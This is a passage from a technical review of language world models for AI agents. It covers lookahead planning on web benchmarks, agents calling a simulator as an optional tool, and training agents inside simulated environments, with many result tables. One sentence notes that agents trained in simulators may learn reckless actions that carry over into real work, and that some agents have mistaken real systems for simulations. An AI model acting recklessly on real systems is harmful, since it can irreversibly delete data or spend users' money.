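| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 35.0 | n/a |
| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2 | 25.0 | 24.0 | n/a |

Lookahead helped on all three benchmarks, though the samples are small. With GPT-4o as the world model, the agent solved about 14 more tasks on VisualWebArena, 11 more on Online-Mind2Web and 5 more on Mind2Web-Live. Chance could easily explain a difference of 5. On VisualWebArena, tree search solved about 20 more tasks by visiting real pages, so predicted pages gave roughly 70% of the benefit of real ones.

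WebDreamer was also much faster than tree search. On the shopping site, the average task took 88 seconds without lookahead, 179 seconds with WebDreamer and 786 seconds with tree search. WebDreamer took 4.5 real actions per task, the same as the agent without lookahead, while tree search took 11.4. Taking fewer real actions gives an agent fewer chances to change something by accident, which matters more on a live site than saving time.

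### Training a smaller simulator

Gu and colleagues trained Dreamer-7B because calling GPT-4o for every candidate action is slow and expensive. A crawler opened web pages and clicked, hovered, typed and selected options more or less at random, taking screenshots before and after each action. A larger open model, Qwen2-VL-72B, then described what had changed. This produced 3.1 million training examples from 1.2 million web addresses.

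Without this training, the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 17.2% on VisualWebArena and 19.2% on Mind2Web-Live as WebDreamer's world model, slightly worse than using no lookahead. Dreamer-7B scored 21.9% on VisualWebArena, and training it on a further 25,000 examples from each of the benchmark's three sites raised its overall score to 23.2%, about level with GPT-4o. The forum score did not improve, probably because the forum's long, crowded pages are hard for a small model to read.

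The crawler's examples probably include few completed purchases, since a program that clicks at random presumably has no account or payment card. If so, Dreamer-7B has had little training in predicting the outcome of a purchase, which is the kind of action an agent most needs to simulate first.

### Simulation or just a second look?

Unlike an ordinary agent, WebDreamer compares several actions and predicts their results. The comparison alone might explain the improvement, since a model's first idea is not always its best. To check, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the scorer rate the proposed actions directly. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, this version did only slightly better than an agent with no lookahead and much worse than the full system.

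In a newer experiment, comparing candidate actions accounted for more of the improvement. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tested GPT-4o in three ways on WebArena-Lite, a 165-task subset of WebArena. It completed 13.9% of tasks when it chose one action at a time, 21.8% when it proposed five and ranked them, and 28.5% when it also saw a predicted result for each. Those rates correspond to 23, 36 and 47 tasks, so 13 of the 24 extra tasks came from ranking several candidates and 11 came from simulation. This estimate is cleaner because all three agents ran in the same software, although GPT-4o was the only model tested as the policy.

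Unusually, the world model in that study was trained to distinguish the result of one action from the result of another. An agent choosing between "Buy now" and "Add to basket" mainly needs to know how the two resulting pages differ, so the researchers collected 7,730 moments at which recorded agents had taken different actions from the same page. During training, the world model described the result of one action. A judge then had to pick which of two real pages the action had led to, using only this description. The world model received its main reward when the judge chose correctly.

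On new examples, the judge picked the right page 80.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% when given descriptions from WebDreamer's small world model. A model trained on the same data to write out the full page scored 47.8%, no better than chance.

Prompted GPT-4o scored only 49.4% on this test, which is hard to reconcile with WebDreamer's results, where GPT-4o was the best world model on all three benchmarks. However, WebDreamer works from screenshots, and its scorer is given the task and the action, while the judge here is given neither. A description could therefore be useful to the scorer but not specific enough for the judge.

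Accurate predictions can greatly improve a weak scorer. The same study trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to pick the best of five web actions. It chose correctly 55.8% of the time when given only the actions and 72.7% when also given their predicted results. GPT-5, without predictions or special training, chose correctly 65.5% of the time. The study did not test GPT-5 with predictions, so it doesn't show how much a strong scorer would gain from them.

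### Why one step ahead beat two or three

WebDreamer did best on Online-Mind2Web when it simulated one step ahead, although looking further ahead should help an agent avoid dead ends. Simulating two or three steps still beat no lookahead, but by a smaller margin.

Errors accumulate over a rollout in any language world model, but Gu and colleagues found a more specific cause in how the model generates actions. From the second step on, it has to generate both the page and the action taken on it, and it tends to generate whatever action would help with the task, even if the predicted page offers no such option. For example, after a click on "Garden furniture", it might generate a click on a $38 kettle. A rollout that starts badly can then end as well as one that starts sensibly, so the scores no longer separate good first actions from bad ones.

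The result is therefore stronger evidence about this simulator than about planning in general. An exact simulator would list only the actions that are actually available, and looking further ahead could then improve results. Some later agents learn how far ahead to look instead of using a fixed horizon.

### Predicting only what changes

Chae and colleagues first tested whether language models could predict the results of web actions. They took 100 tasks from WebArena and had people record correct solutions. In the first test, a model was given a page and the correct action, and chose between the real next page and a similar page from the same session. Guessing would give 50%. Four leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 54.75%, and people did far better.

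In the second test, the models had to pick the correct action from ten options. They averaged 49% accuracy with only the current page as input. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53% to 73% when the input also included the outcome of each action.

Chae and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a world model but could make good use of one. The claim that they lacked one seems too strong. The wrong answer in the first test was a page that closely resembled the right one, so a model could know roughly what a button does and still fail. WebDreamer also got useful predictions out of GPT-4o with only a prompt. The claim that the models could use a world model is better supported, and it is why Chae and colleagues built the World-Model-Augmented (WMA) web agent.

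Most of a page stays the same after a click, yet a whole page takes about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) on average, even in outline form. For the WMA agent's training data, a program matched the items on the page before and after each action and listed which ones the action had added, deleted or updated. A language model then turned the list into a short description, such as that the price had changed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to predict these descriptions from about 14,000 recorded steps.

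At each decision, the policy proposes several actions, the world model describes what each would change, and a scorer picks the best. The scorer is a second Llama model, trained on recorded solutions to estimate progress. The third step of a six-step solution, for example, counts as 3/6, or 0.5. This scale is finer than WebDreamer's three grades, but it assumes that every step makes equal progress toward the goal.

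With the WMA agent, the success rate on WebArena's 812 tasks rose from 12.8% to 16.6% using GPT-4o as the policy, and from 9.4% to 13.5% using the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Tree search reached 19.2% with GPT-4o, but it took 748 seconds per task, compared with 140 for the WMA agent, and cost 6.8 times as much in model fees.

The gains varied greatly between sites. With GPT-4o-mini, success rose from 11.6% to 22.3% on the map site but only from 18.8% to 19.3% on the shopping site. Chae and colleagues suggest that the shop's search results are too varied for the model to learn. Product lists were also the main source of drift in the simulated WebShop.

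They then took the system apart on a sample of 200 tasks, using GPT-4o-mini as the policy:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full WMA agent | 22.0% |
| Scores actions without predicting their results | 18.0% |
| Uses prompted GPT-4o-mini as the world model, without training | 17.5% |
| Predicts the whole next page | 14.5% |

Two of the three versions with a simulator did no better than the one without. The whole-page version did worse even though it had been trained, presumably because the important change was lost among the copied items. A poor simulator can be worse than none, as was also the case with the untrained 7-billion-parameter model in WebDreamer.

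Even the trained world model made many mistakes. In a sample of 50 faulty predictions, 42% included things that should not have been there, such as products the shop did not sell. Another 26% were wrong about how part of a page worked. In one case, the model predicted that a search would succeed although the agent had not cleared the old text from the search box. Another 24% were true but too vague to be useful. Invented products are the most worrying of these errors because they can make a bad action look successful.

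### Web agents without a separate simulator in 2026

All the lookahead results so far come from agents that failed at most of their tasks, and most of these agents used GPT-4o or a weaker model as the policy. Agents without a separate simulator have since improved far more than lookahead improved those older agents.

The clearest example is Online-Mind2Web. Xue, Qi and colleagues, who created the benchmark, found in 2025 that most agents did no better on it than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The exception was OpenAI's Operator. *Avenir-Web* (2026) lists SeeAct at 30.0% and Operator at 58.3%, and reports 53.7% for its own open-source agent. A Princeton results page, *SeeAct*, lists SeeAct with GPT-5 at 42.3%. The newer model improved SeeAct by about 12 points, slightly more than the 11 points WebDreamer gained from simulation.

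In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 92.8% on this benchmark from screenshots alone, and the announcement mentions no separate simulator. Microsoft ran the same model in its own software on all 300 tasks and got 86.7%. eCommerceNews quotes a technical lead at Browserbase, which tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, as giving a figure of 84% for that model. WebDreamer's best score was 37%.

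Small differences between these scores mean little because the websites are live and keep changing, and Gu and colleagues used only 100 of the tasks. OSU NLP's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* reports human and automatic grading separately, and gives the agreement between its automatic judge and human graders as 85.7%. That is too low to give much weight to the gap between 87% and 93%, but a gap of 50 points is still meaningful.

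On WebArena, reported success rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). The improvement came partly from better models and partly from better harnesses, meaning the software that shows a model each page and carries out its actions. Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026), in *WebChallenger*, show how much the harness can matter. Their agent reads a page section by section and handles jobs such as filling in a form as a single action. It also explores each site in advance and stores a map of it. These are results on WebArena-Lite, where *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* ran its comparison:

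| Agent | Model | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | GPT-4o | 13.9% | *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* |
| Five candidates with predicted results | GPT-4o | 28.5% | *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* |
| Simple harness | GLM-4-32B | 19.4% | Hwang and colleagues |
| WebChallenger | GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | Hwang and colleagues |
| WebChallenger without the map | GLM-4-32B | 51.2% | Hwang and colleagues |
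| WebChallenger | GLM-4-32B | 58.8% | Hwang and colleagues |
| WebChallenger | GPT-5 | 68.7% | Hwang and colleagues |

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4o, did much better in a good harness than GPT-4o did with lookahead. Trouble reading long pages and operating menus and forms therefore probably held the older agents back more than a lack of foresight did, and predicting the next page does not fix those problems.

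The stored map is a partial world model because it records what happened when the program clicked on each item, though it was built from observation instead of learned by a network. Removing it lowered the score by 7.6 points, about as much as simulation added in the GPT-4o experiment. *ActionEngine* (2026) goes further and stores each application as a set of states with the actions that connect them. It then writes a whole program for a task in a single planning step. It reached 91.2% on WebArena, which suggests that explicit knowledge of what actions do can help agents. On a site that an agent visits often, looking up the result of a click may take less computation and be more reliable than having a language model predict it.

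The newest successor benchmark, *WebArena-Pro*, is harder. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 tasks for 20 sites modelled on services such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb, and discarded any task that a language-model agent solved at the first attempt. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place with 62.3%. Both are general coding agents with a browser attached, and Kerboua and colleagues mention no simulator in describing the set-up. Simpler agents that choose one browser action at a time reached at most 30.3%. Two tied at that score, and one of them used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached 48.0% in a coding harness. Kerboua and colleagues caution that such comparisons do not separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

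Researchers differ on how much engineering a strong model needs. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that recent models with fairly light harnesses often match or beat more elaborate systems. That fits the success of general coding agents on WebArena-Pro and suggests that a component that helped GPT-4o may not be worth adding to a newer model.

The share of failures that lookahead has removed in past tests gives a rough estimate of how much it would add today. On Online-Mind2Web, WebDreamer turned 11 of 74 failures into successes, or 15%. On WebArena, the WMA agent with GPT-4o removed about 4% of failures. If lookahead removed the same shares of the failures that remain, it would add at most about one point to GPT-5.4's score on Online-Mind2Web and between two and six points to the best scores on WebArena-Pro.

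The real figure could be lower because current models reason at length before they act, and may already consider what a click would do without a separate simulator. It could also be higher, because a newer model would make a better simulator than GPT-4o did, and the remaining failures may include more cases that require planning ahead. To find out, someone would have to run a 2026 model in the same harness with and without simulation, as the 2026 study did with GPT-4o. There is good evidence that lookahead modestly helped weak web agents, but no evidence here that strong ones need it.

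Success rates also don't measure how well simulation prevents harmful actions, which was much of the original reason for using it. WebArena-Pro resets its sites before every task, so an agent that orders the wrong kettle gets the same zero as one that gives up without ordering anything, even though the wrong order would spend someone's money on a real site.

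## When agents call a simulator and how they use its answers

The software in WebDreamer and the WMA agent runs the world model before every action, so the language model never decides whether to simulate. A developer can instead offer the simulator as an optional tool and let the language model call it when a prediction would help. This could save a lot of computation, since the results of most clicks are obvious. But the agent then has to notice that an action is risky, request a useful prediction and act sensibly on the answer.

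### A choice between acting and simulating

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether agents can do this. At each turn, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and where to try it, $c_t$:

$$(c_t, a_t) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g), \qquad c_t \in \{\text{real},\ \text{simulated}\}.$$

The agent's history records the results of both real and simulated actions, labeled accordingly, but only real actions change the environment. Suppose an agent simulates clicking "buy" on the larger of two kettles, and the simulator predicts a $52 charge. The agent then selects the smaller kettle and clicks "buy" for real. Its history now contains two purchases, and it has to keep track of which one happened.

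### Nine models with an exact simulator

The researchers tested nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In the four interactive tasks, an agent had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, find an object in a simulated house, move objects with a robot arm, or push boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment in its current state, so simulator errors can't explain the results.

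The models also answered questions from four benchmarks of spatial reasoning about pictures (3DSRBench, MMSI Bench, SAT and Spatial-MM Object). For these questions, the simulator was Wan2.1, a video generator that produced images from the agent's written request, sometimes with visible flaws.

Each model worked under three conditions: with the simulator hidden, with the simulator as an optional tool, and with instructions to simulate before every real action. The table gives success rates on the interactive tasks. The published rates imply 684 episodes per model in each condition. The last two columns describe the optional condition, and the last column includes only episodes with at least one simulation.

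| Model | Hidden | Optional | Compulsory | Episodes with a simulation | Simulations in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% | 2.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% | 5.0 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% | 4.8 |
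| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% | 6.2 |

Six of the nine models did worse with the optional simulator than without it, and all nine did worse when they had to use it. Qian and colleagues put the loss at up to 5%, but Llama-4-Maverick lost 8 points even with the optional simulator, which it used in nearly every episode.

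On the visual questions, five models simulated in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. Average accuracy changed by at most one point when the simulator became available. Skipping the simulator may have been sensible on these questions, since a flawed video clip is weak evidence about a photograph.

The GPT-5 family was the exception on the interactive tasks, though its gains were small. GPT-5 gained one point, or about six episodes. It improved most on the frozen lake (from 77% to 89%) and in Sokoban (from 6% to 14%), where one wrong move can ruin an attempt, and got slightly worse at finding objects in the house, where an agent can turn round. The simulator cannot account for all of the changes on the lake and in Sokoban, although a tool meant to prevent irreversible mistakes could be expected to help there. Across those two tasks, 27 outcomes changed, but GPT-5 simulated in only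 22 episodes.

### Loops, vague requests and false confirmation

To find out what went wrong, Qian and colleagues read 60 cases in which the outcome had changed, defined categories of help and harm, and had GPT-4o apply them to the remaining cases. GPT-4o's main label matched theirs in 82% of the 60 cases they had read.

On the interactive tasks, simulation helped mostly with planning and with understanding the situation. When it hurt performance, agents often repeated actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. Others misread the predictions or lost sight of the goal. The loops could be severe. GPT-4o-mini simulated in only about a quarter of episodes, but when it did, it averaged nine simulations per episode, with a limit of 15 turns.

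Failures on the visual questions often began with a vague request to the simulator, which produced an ambiguous image that misled the agent further. Agents also used the simulator to confirm a single guess. An agent that thinks a chair moved left can ask for an image of the chair moving left, receive one, and become more confident whether or not the guess was right. The example in the researchers' prompt makes nearly the same request. The researchers suggest simulating several rival guesses and comparing each with the real picture.

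Success also fell as the number of simulations rose, but agents may simulate more when a task is hard, so the extra simulations may not have caused the failures. *World Models Meet Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained to simulate selectively was also less accurate on examples where it simulated repeatedly, and that these examples were harder.

Qian and colleagues put the misuse of predictions at about 15%. A similar share of interactive episodes, 14%, went from success to failure when the simulator became available, while 11% went from failure to success. Many of these changes had nothing to do with predictions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B simulated in only one of its 300 navigation episodes, yet 93 outcomes changed. GPT-5 never simulated on the visual questions, but 13% of its answers on 3DSRBench still changed between right and wrong. Chance or the longer prompt describing the tool must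 explain the changes that occurred without simulation. The average net loss of about three points across the nine models is better evidence of harm than the 15%.

### What the turn limit contributed

The rules of the test made simulation expensive. In the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, a simulation uses up one of the 15 turns, just as a real action does. When simulation was compulsory, GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in episodes of 14.4 turns, which left it about two turns for acting. On the navigation task it had less than one. Its fall from 27% to 4% therefore probably has more to do with running out of turns than with misunderstanding predictions. (The researchers report no meaningful difference in episode length between conditions, but GPT-4o-mini's robot-arm episodes went from 4 turns with the simulator hidden to 9 when it was optional and nearly 15 when it was compulsory.)

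The prompts also described the simulator to agents as "predictive, not authoritative", so an agent that gave its predictions little weight was partly following instructions. On the interactive tasks, however, the predictions were exact.

These rules help explain why compulsory simulation failed here but helped WebDreamer, whose software manages the simulations for the language model without using up real actions. In *WM-R1*, Han and Qian (2026; a different Qian) used a phone simulator in this way with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the same nine models. Its success rate on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, rose from 22.4% to 28.7%. In Qian and colleagues' test, the same model's success rate fell from 20% to 8% under compulsory simulation. Their results are therefore evidence against leaving these models to manage their own simulations, but much weaker evidence against lookahead itself.

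### Learning how far to look ahead

As one remedy, Qian and colleagues propose reinforcement learning that rewards useful simulations and discourages needless ones. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach in text environments. Before each real action, its agent chooses a planning horizon $K_t$ between zero and a maximum (five steps in ALFWorld, for example). If $K_t$ is zero, the agent acts at once. Otherwise, the policy and a fine-tuned world model generate a rollout of $K_t$ steps, which the policy reads before choosing an action.

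A simple version of the system prompts the language model to pick the horizon. The trained version adds a small layer to the network that predicts it. Training this layer is difficult because expert demonstrations show which action to take but not how far to look ahead. Liu and colleagues therefore create the missing labels. At each step of a demonstration, they replay the expert's actions in the world model for different numbers of steps. They then check how likely the initial policy $\pi_0$ is to choose the expert's action $a_t^*$ after reading each rollout $\hat\tau_t^{(k)}$. The label is the horizon that helps most after a charge $\lambda$ for each imagined step, where $s_t$ is the current situation as text:

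$$\tilde K_t = \arg\max_{0 \le k \le K_{\max}} \left[\log \pi_0\big(a_t^* \mid s_t, \hat\tau_t^{(k)}\big) - \lambda k\right].$$

For example, suppose the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 50% without a rollout, 70% with one step and 75% with two. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the scores are about −0.69, −0.56 and −0.69, so the label is one step. A weakness of this method is that every rollout begins with the expert's action, so a rollout may raise the probability by revealing that action rather than by showing its consequences.

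Next, the policy learns to imitate the expert using rollouts of the labelled length, while the added layer learns to predict the labels. Finally, the agent trains in the real environment with reinforcement learning. Its reward falls by 0.2 for each imagined step and by 0.01 for each real one, so looking ahead increases the total reward only if it improves the result by more than the penalty.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on household tasks, science experiments, online shopping and the use of online services. These are the success rates with Qwen3-8B as the policy. For StableToolBench, the figure is the pass rate on tasks that the available tools can solve. "Imitation" means training on the expert demonstrations alone.

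| Environment | Prompted, no lookahead | Prompted, chosen horizon | Imitation | Best other trained method | Trained Imagine-then-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 19.3% | 41.4% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |
| SciWorld (new tasks) | 8.6% | 19.9% | 49.7% | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| WebShop | 18.6% | 25.3% | 52.3% | 61.2% | 68.1% |
| StableToolBench | 26% | 35% | 42% | 44% | 68% |

Reinforcement learning was essential, since without it the agent succeeded at 71.4% of ALFWorld tasks, barely more than with imitation alone. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from practice in the real environment rather than better lookahead, because the imitation agent had no such practice. VAGEN, another reinforcement learning method, reached 78.9%.

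Agents also did better when they chose the horizon than when it was fixed. With fixed horizons, success on ALFWorld peaked at three steps, then fell as predictions became less accurate. Random horizons did worse than chosen ones and used more computation. WebDreamer did best at one step, so the best fixed horizon evidently depends on the simulator and the task.

Much of the prompted version's gain came from extra computation. An agent without a world model that used a similar amount of computation to choose among several candidate actions reached 36.4% on ALFWorld. Lookahead added five points to that score, and ten in the equivalent comparison of trained agents. The trained agent with lookahead was also slow, taking a median of 14 seconds per step, more than half of it on simulation.

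### Learning when to call the simulator

*Imagine-then-Plan* answers part of Qian and colleagues' finding by showing that a small model can learn whether a rollout is worth running. But a dedicated layer makes that choice, and the software then inserts the rollout into the prompt, so the agent never has to formulate its own request. Liu and colleagues also used text environments rather than the visual tasks on which the nine models struggled.

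Han and Qian's phone agent calls the simulator itself while reasoning. If the simulator predicts that a proposed tap will do nothing, the agent can adjust the tap's position before touching the real phone. Reinforcement learning rewarded successful runs slightly more if they used fewer simulations than average, and penalized failed runs more if they used fewer than average. Over training, the agent's calls fell from about 4.2 to 1.8 per run while its reward rose. By the end, it simulated mainly on unfamiliar screens or when a mistake would have serious consequences, and seldom before typing text or pressing the home button.

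The trained agent, again based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, succeeded at 39.8% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 28.7% for the untrained model in the fixed loop. Part of this gain came from training inside the simulator rather than from calling it well. A version that acted without reasoning first, and so presumably without simulating, reached 34.6%, so reasoning and simulation together added about five points.

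*World Models Meet Language Models* provides some evidence that training can also improve how a model interprets predictions. Its model called the simulator on 42.5% of examples, mostly those involving movement or complicated spatial relations. In the cases shown, it followed a rollout that corrected its reasoning and rejected misleading ones.

### Whether stronger models would do better

Newer models can still do badly without training. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* tested the prompted version of *Imagine-then-Plan* on Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4-mini, with each model serving as its own simulator. The agent did worse than with no simulator in seven of eight comparisons. In the worst case, GPT-5.4-mini's success on ALFWorld fell from 50% to 31%. Inaccurate simulation explains much of the poor performance. Gemma 4's predictions for ALFWorld matched the real response less than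 2% of the time. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had fine-tuned their simulator.

The study's own system takes over some of the agent's work of judging which predictions to trust. It improves the predictions, measures the world model's confidence in each one, and hides those below a threshold. This raised Gemma 4's average success rate from 34% to 39% but left GPT-5.4-mini's at 56%. The researchers suggest that the stronger model could already work out the effects of most actions from its general knowledge and the history.

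If so, low use of a simulator could reflect good judgement or overconfidence. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) finds that a simple linear formula can predict from a model's internal activity whether it needs a tool, before it has written anything. Steering the model with this signal reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. The tools were not world models, but the result suggests that a model can represent the need for help and still fail to act on it, and training could plausibly correct this.

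The evidence is fairly clear that most of the 2025 models could not use an optional simulator well under these rules, but it is weak evidence about the best current models. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, had roughly no net benefit or loss from the simulator, and Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost. Greater capability may not be enough, since 2026 models have also made little use of optional safety predictions. Training foresight into the policy itself would remove the need to decide whether to call a tool.

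With an exact simulator, researchers could directly check whether an agent's choice not to simulate reflects good judgement or overconfidence, which success rates alone can't show. They could take each episode in which the agent chose not to simulate and then failed, run the action that caused the failure in a copy of the environment, and see whether the simulator would have predicted the failure.

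## Training agents inside simulated environments

During training, the simulator replaces the environment. The finished agent can work without the simulator, so it does not have to decide when to consult it. If the training goes well, the agent has already learned some of what it would otherwise have to work out by looking ahead, which avoids a delay before each action. But it may also learn the simulator's mistakes, and its developers may not notice until it starts real work.

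### The training loop

Most of these systems repeat the same cycle:

1. The agent receives a task, such as buying a kettle for under $40, and a starting page.
2. The agent chooses an action, and a language world model writes the page that follows. They take turns until the agent finishes or reaches a step limit.
3. A scorer, often the world model itself, reads the attempt and gives it a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
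4. After several attempts at the same task, reinforcement learning makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

Many developers also mix in real experience, either as recordings of successful runs or as practice in the real environment.

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for replacing the real environment with a simulated one. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and realistic environments often run in virtual machines, so running many copies is slow and expensive. Live websites change between attempts and can give false feedback. Few can be reset, and an agent exploring by trial and error may permanently delete something. Suitable tasks are also scarce, because a person has to check that each one is possible.

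*Qwen-AgentWorld* puts less weight on cost. It argues that a developer can instruct a simulator to create situations that a real environment rarely produces.

Reckless actions are also harmless in a simulator. This helps exploration, but an agent could learn to act recklessly and continue doing so in real work, and some agents have mistaken real systems for simulations.

### DreamGym's three parts

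Chen and colleagues' system, DreamGym, consists of an experience model, a replay buffer and a task generator.

The experience model is a language world model that works with simplified text, such as a list of the products and buttons on a page. To make a prediction, it reads the history, the task and a few similar past transitions, reasons about what the action would do, and returns the next state and a reward. It needs the task, which a world model can usually omit, to judge whether the agent has succeeded. To train it, the researchers took public recordings of agents and had a language model explain why each action led to its result. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the explanations and results.

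The replay buffer stores past transitions. It starts with real recordings and adds simulated transitions as the agent practises, so the examples reflect the agent's changing behaviour. An early mistake by the simulator could therefore become an example for later predictions.

The task generator writes variations on tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. For $n$ attempts with rewards $r_i$ and mean reward $\bar r$, the value of a task is the variance:

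$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

With eight attempts, a task scores 0.25 if the agent succeeds four times, 0.11 if it succeeds once, and 0 if it always succeeds or always fails. Tasks the agent always fails may be impossible, and it has little left to learn from tasks it always solves. Limiting the share of generated tasks keeps the original ones in use.

The researchers trained three small language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on WebShop, ALFWorld and WebArena-Lite. These are the average success rates of the three when training used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with others at the same task:

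| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recordings | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Practice in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| Practice in DreamGym | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then real practice | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

The figure of zero excludes the real recordings used to train the experience model, but DreamGym does not need many of them. An experience model trained on 10,000 recorded steps was enough to train an agent to more than 50% on WebShop.

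Simulated practice was about as good as real practice on WebShop. On ALFWorld it was five points worse, and no better than imitating recordings. Simulated practice followed by a little real practice did best on both, with a sixteenth of the real steps that real practice alone used. With PPO, an older algorithm, the combination's advantage over real practice alone shrank to about four points on WebShop and almost nothing on ALFWorld.

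On WebArena-Lite, DreamGym nearly doubled the success rate, but this was only about nine more tasks out of 165. Training there also took between a fifth and a third of the time. Chen and colleagues mention success rates above 30% on this benchmark, but none of their listed results for it reaches 15%.

Removing any of the three parts lowered success on WebArena-Lite, from 13.3% to 9.7% without the replay buffer, and to 7.3% without the task generator or without the experience model's reasoning. Some of what the agents learned transferred to other tasks. Agents trained on simulated shopping beat imitation-trained agents on WebArena, and agents trained on simulated WebArena tasks beat them on shopping, but web training did not transfer well to household tasks.

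### DynaWeb and WebEvolver

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to full web pages. Its agent had 8 billion parameters and had already learned from recordings. The world model, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, describes what an action would change, then writes out the changed page. Each simulated run lasts at most five steps and can start partway through a recorded task, so the agent practises later stages as well as early ones. During training, the researchers replaced half of the simulated runs with expert recordings.

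DynaWeb raised the agent's success rate on WebArena from 15.8% to 31.0%. WebRL, which trains on an agent's exploration of real environments, reached 26.7%, and an agent of the same size that used a world model for lookahead reached 22.4%. Much of DynaWeb's gain depended on the quality of the simulator. When the simulator was GPT-oss-120b without fine-tuning and everything else stayed the same, the agent reached only 20.9%. On WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites, the agent reached 35.4% with the fine-tuned simulator and 28.6% with the untuned one.

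The agent also needed real recordings. When it practised only on simulated runs, it did worse than the agent the researchers started with. A mix with about 40% real runs was enough for a large improvement, and more real data added little.

The best length for a simulated run was four or five steps. Ding and colleagues' own accuracy figures help explain why. The world model matched 97% of changes within a page, but about 36% of actions led to a new page, and a judge rated 12% of those predictions completely wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that a five-step run contains at least one completely wrong page is

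$$1 - (1 - 0.36 \times 0.12)^5 \approx 0.20,$$

and for a ten-step run it is about 0.36.

A simulator can also become less accurate as the agent improves, because the agent reaches situations that were missing from the simulator's training. The simulator's responses then stop resembling those of any real environment, which *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls "hallucination drift". *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by retraining the simulator alongside the agent. Both are versions of Llama-3.3-70B. In each round, the agent attempts tasks on real websites, and the original Llama model judges which attempts succeeded. The agent learns to repeat the actions in the successful attempts, and the simulator learns to predict the pages.

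Practice on real websites raised the agent's success on 473 WebVoyager tasks from 33.0% to 38.7% after one round, but two more rounds brought no further gain. Fang and colleagues then had the agent retry the tasks it had failed inside the simulator, for up to seven steps, and added the runs judged successful to its training data. This raised success to 42.5%. Synthetic runs generated without a world model raised it only to 39.0%, so the simulator accounts for about 17 extra tasks. Using the same simulator for two-step lookahead, with GPT-4o as the scorer, raised success further to 51.4%. Lookahead therefore added more than simulated training, the opposite of DynaWeb's result.

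Retraining improved the simulator. GPT-4o's overall rating of its predicted pages rose from 39% before training to 43% after one round and 52% after two. But the final version's rating fell from 73% for the first page to 45% for the third, and the practice runs lasted up to seven pages.

Fang and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because the agent is learning which actions make sense, not the content of the pages. In one example, the simulator listed the wrong projects after a search on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but its menu for sorting by popularity worked, so the agent could still learn to use it. The argument is weaker when the invented content decides whether the task succeeds. If an agent fails on the real site and then succeeds in the simulator, a judge that sees only the simulated run can't tell whether the agent found a better method or the simulated site was easier.

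### Environments that differ from reality on purpose

The Qwen team trained agents in simulations it had deliberately made unlike real environments, as well as in more realistic ones. It used the larger of its two world models as the simulator, and most of the agents were versions of a 35-billion-parameter model. In "plain" simulation, the world model is meant to respond as the real environment would, while in "controlled" simulation it also follows instructions that change its behaviour.

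| Benchmark | Before | Plain simulation | Controlled simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval (digital assistant) | 65.4 | 69.7 | n/a |
| QwenClawBench (digital assistant) | 47.9 | 55.0 | n/a |
| Tool Decathlon (tool use) | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark (tool use) | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| WideSearch (web research) | 34.0 | n/a | 50.3 |

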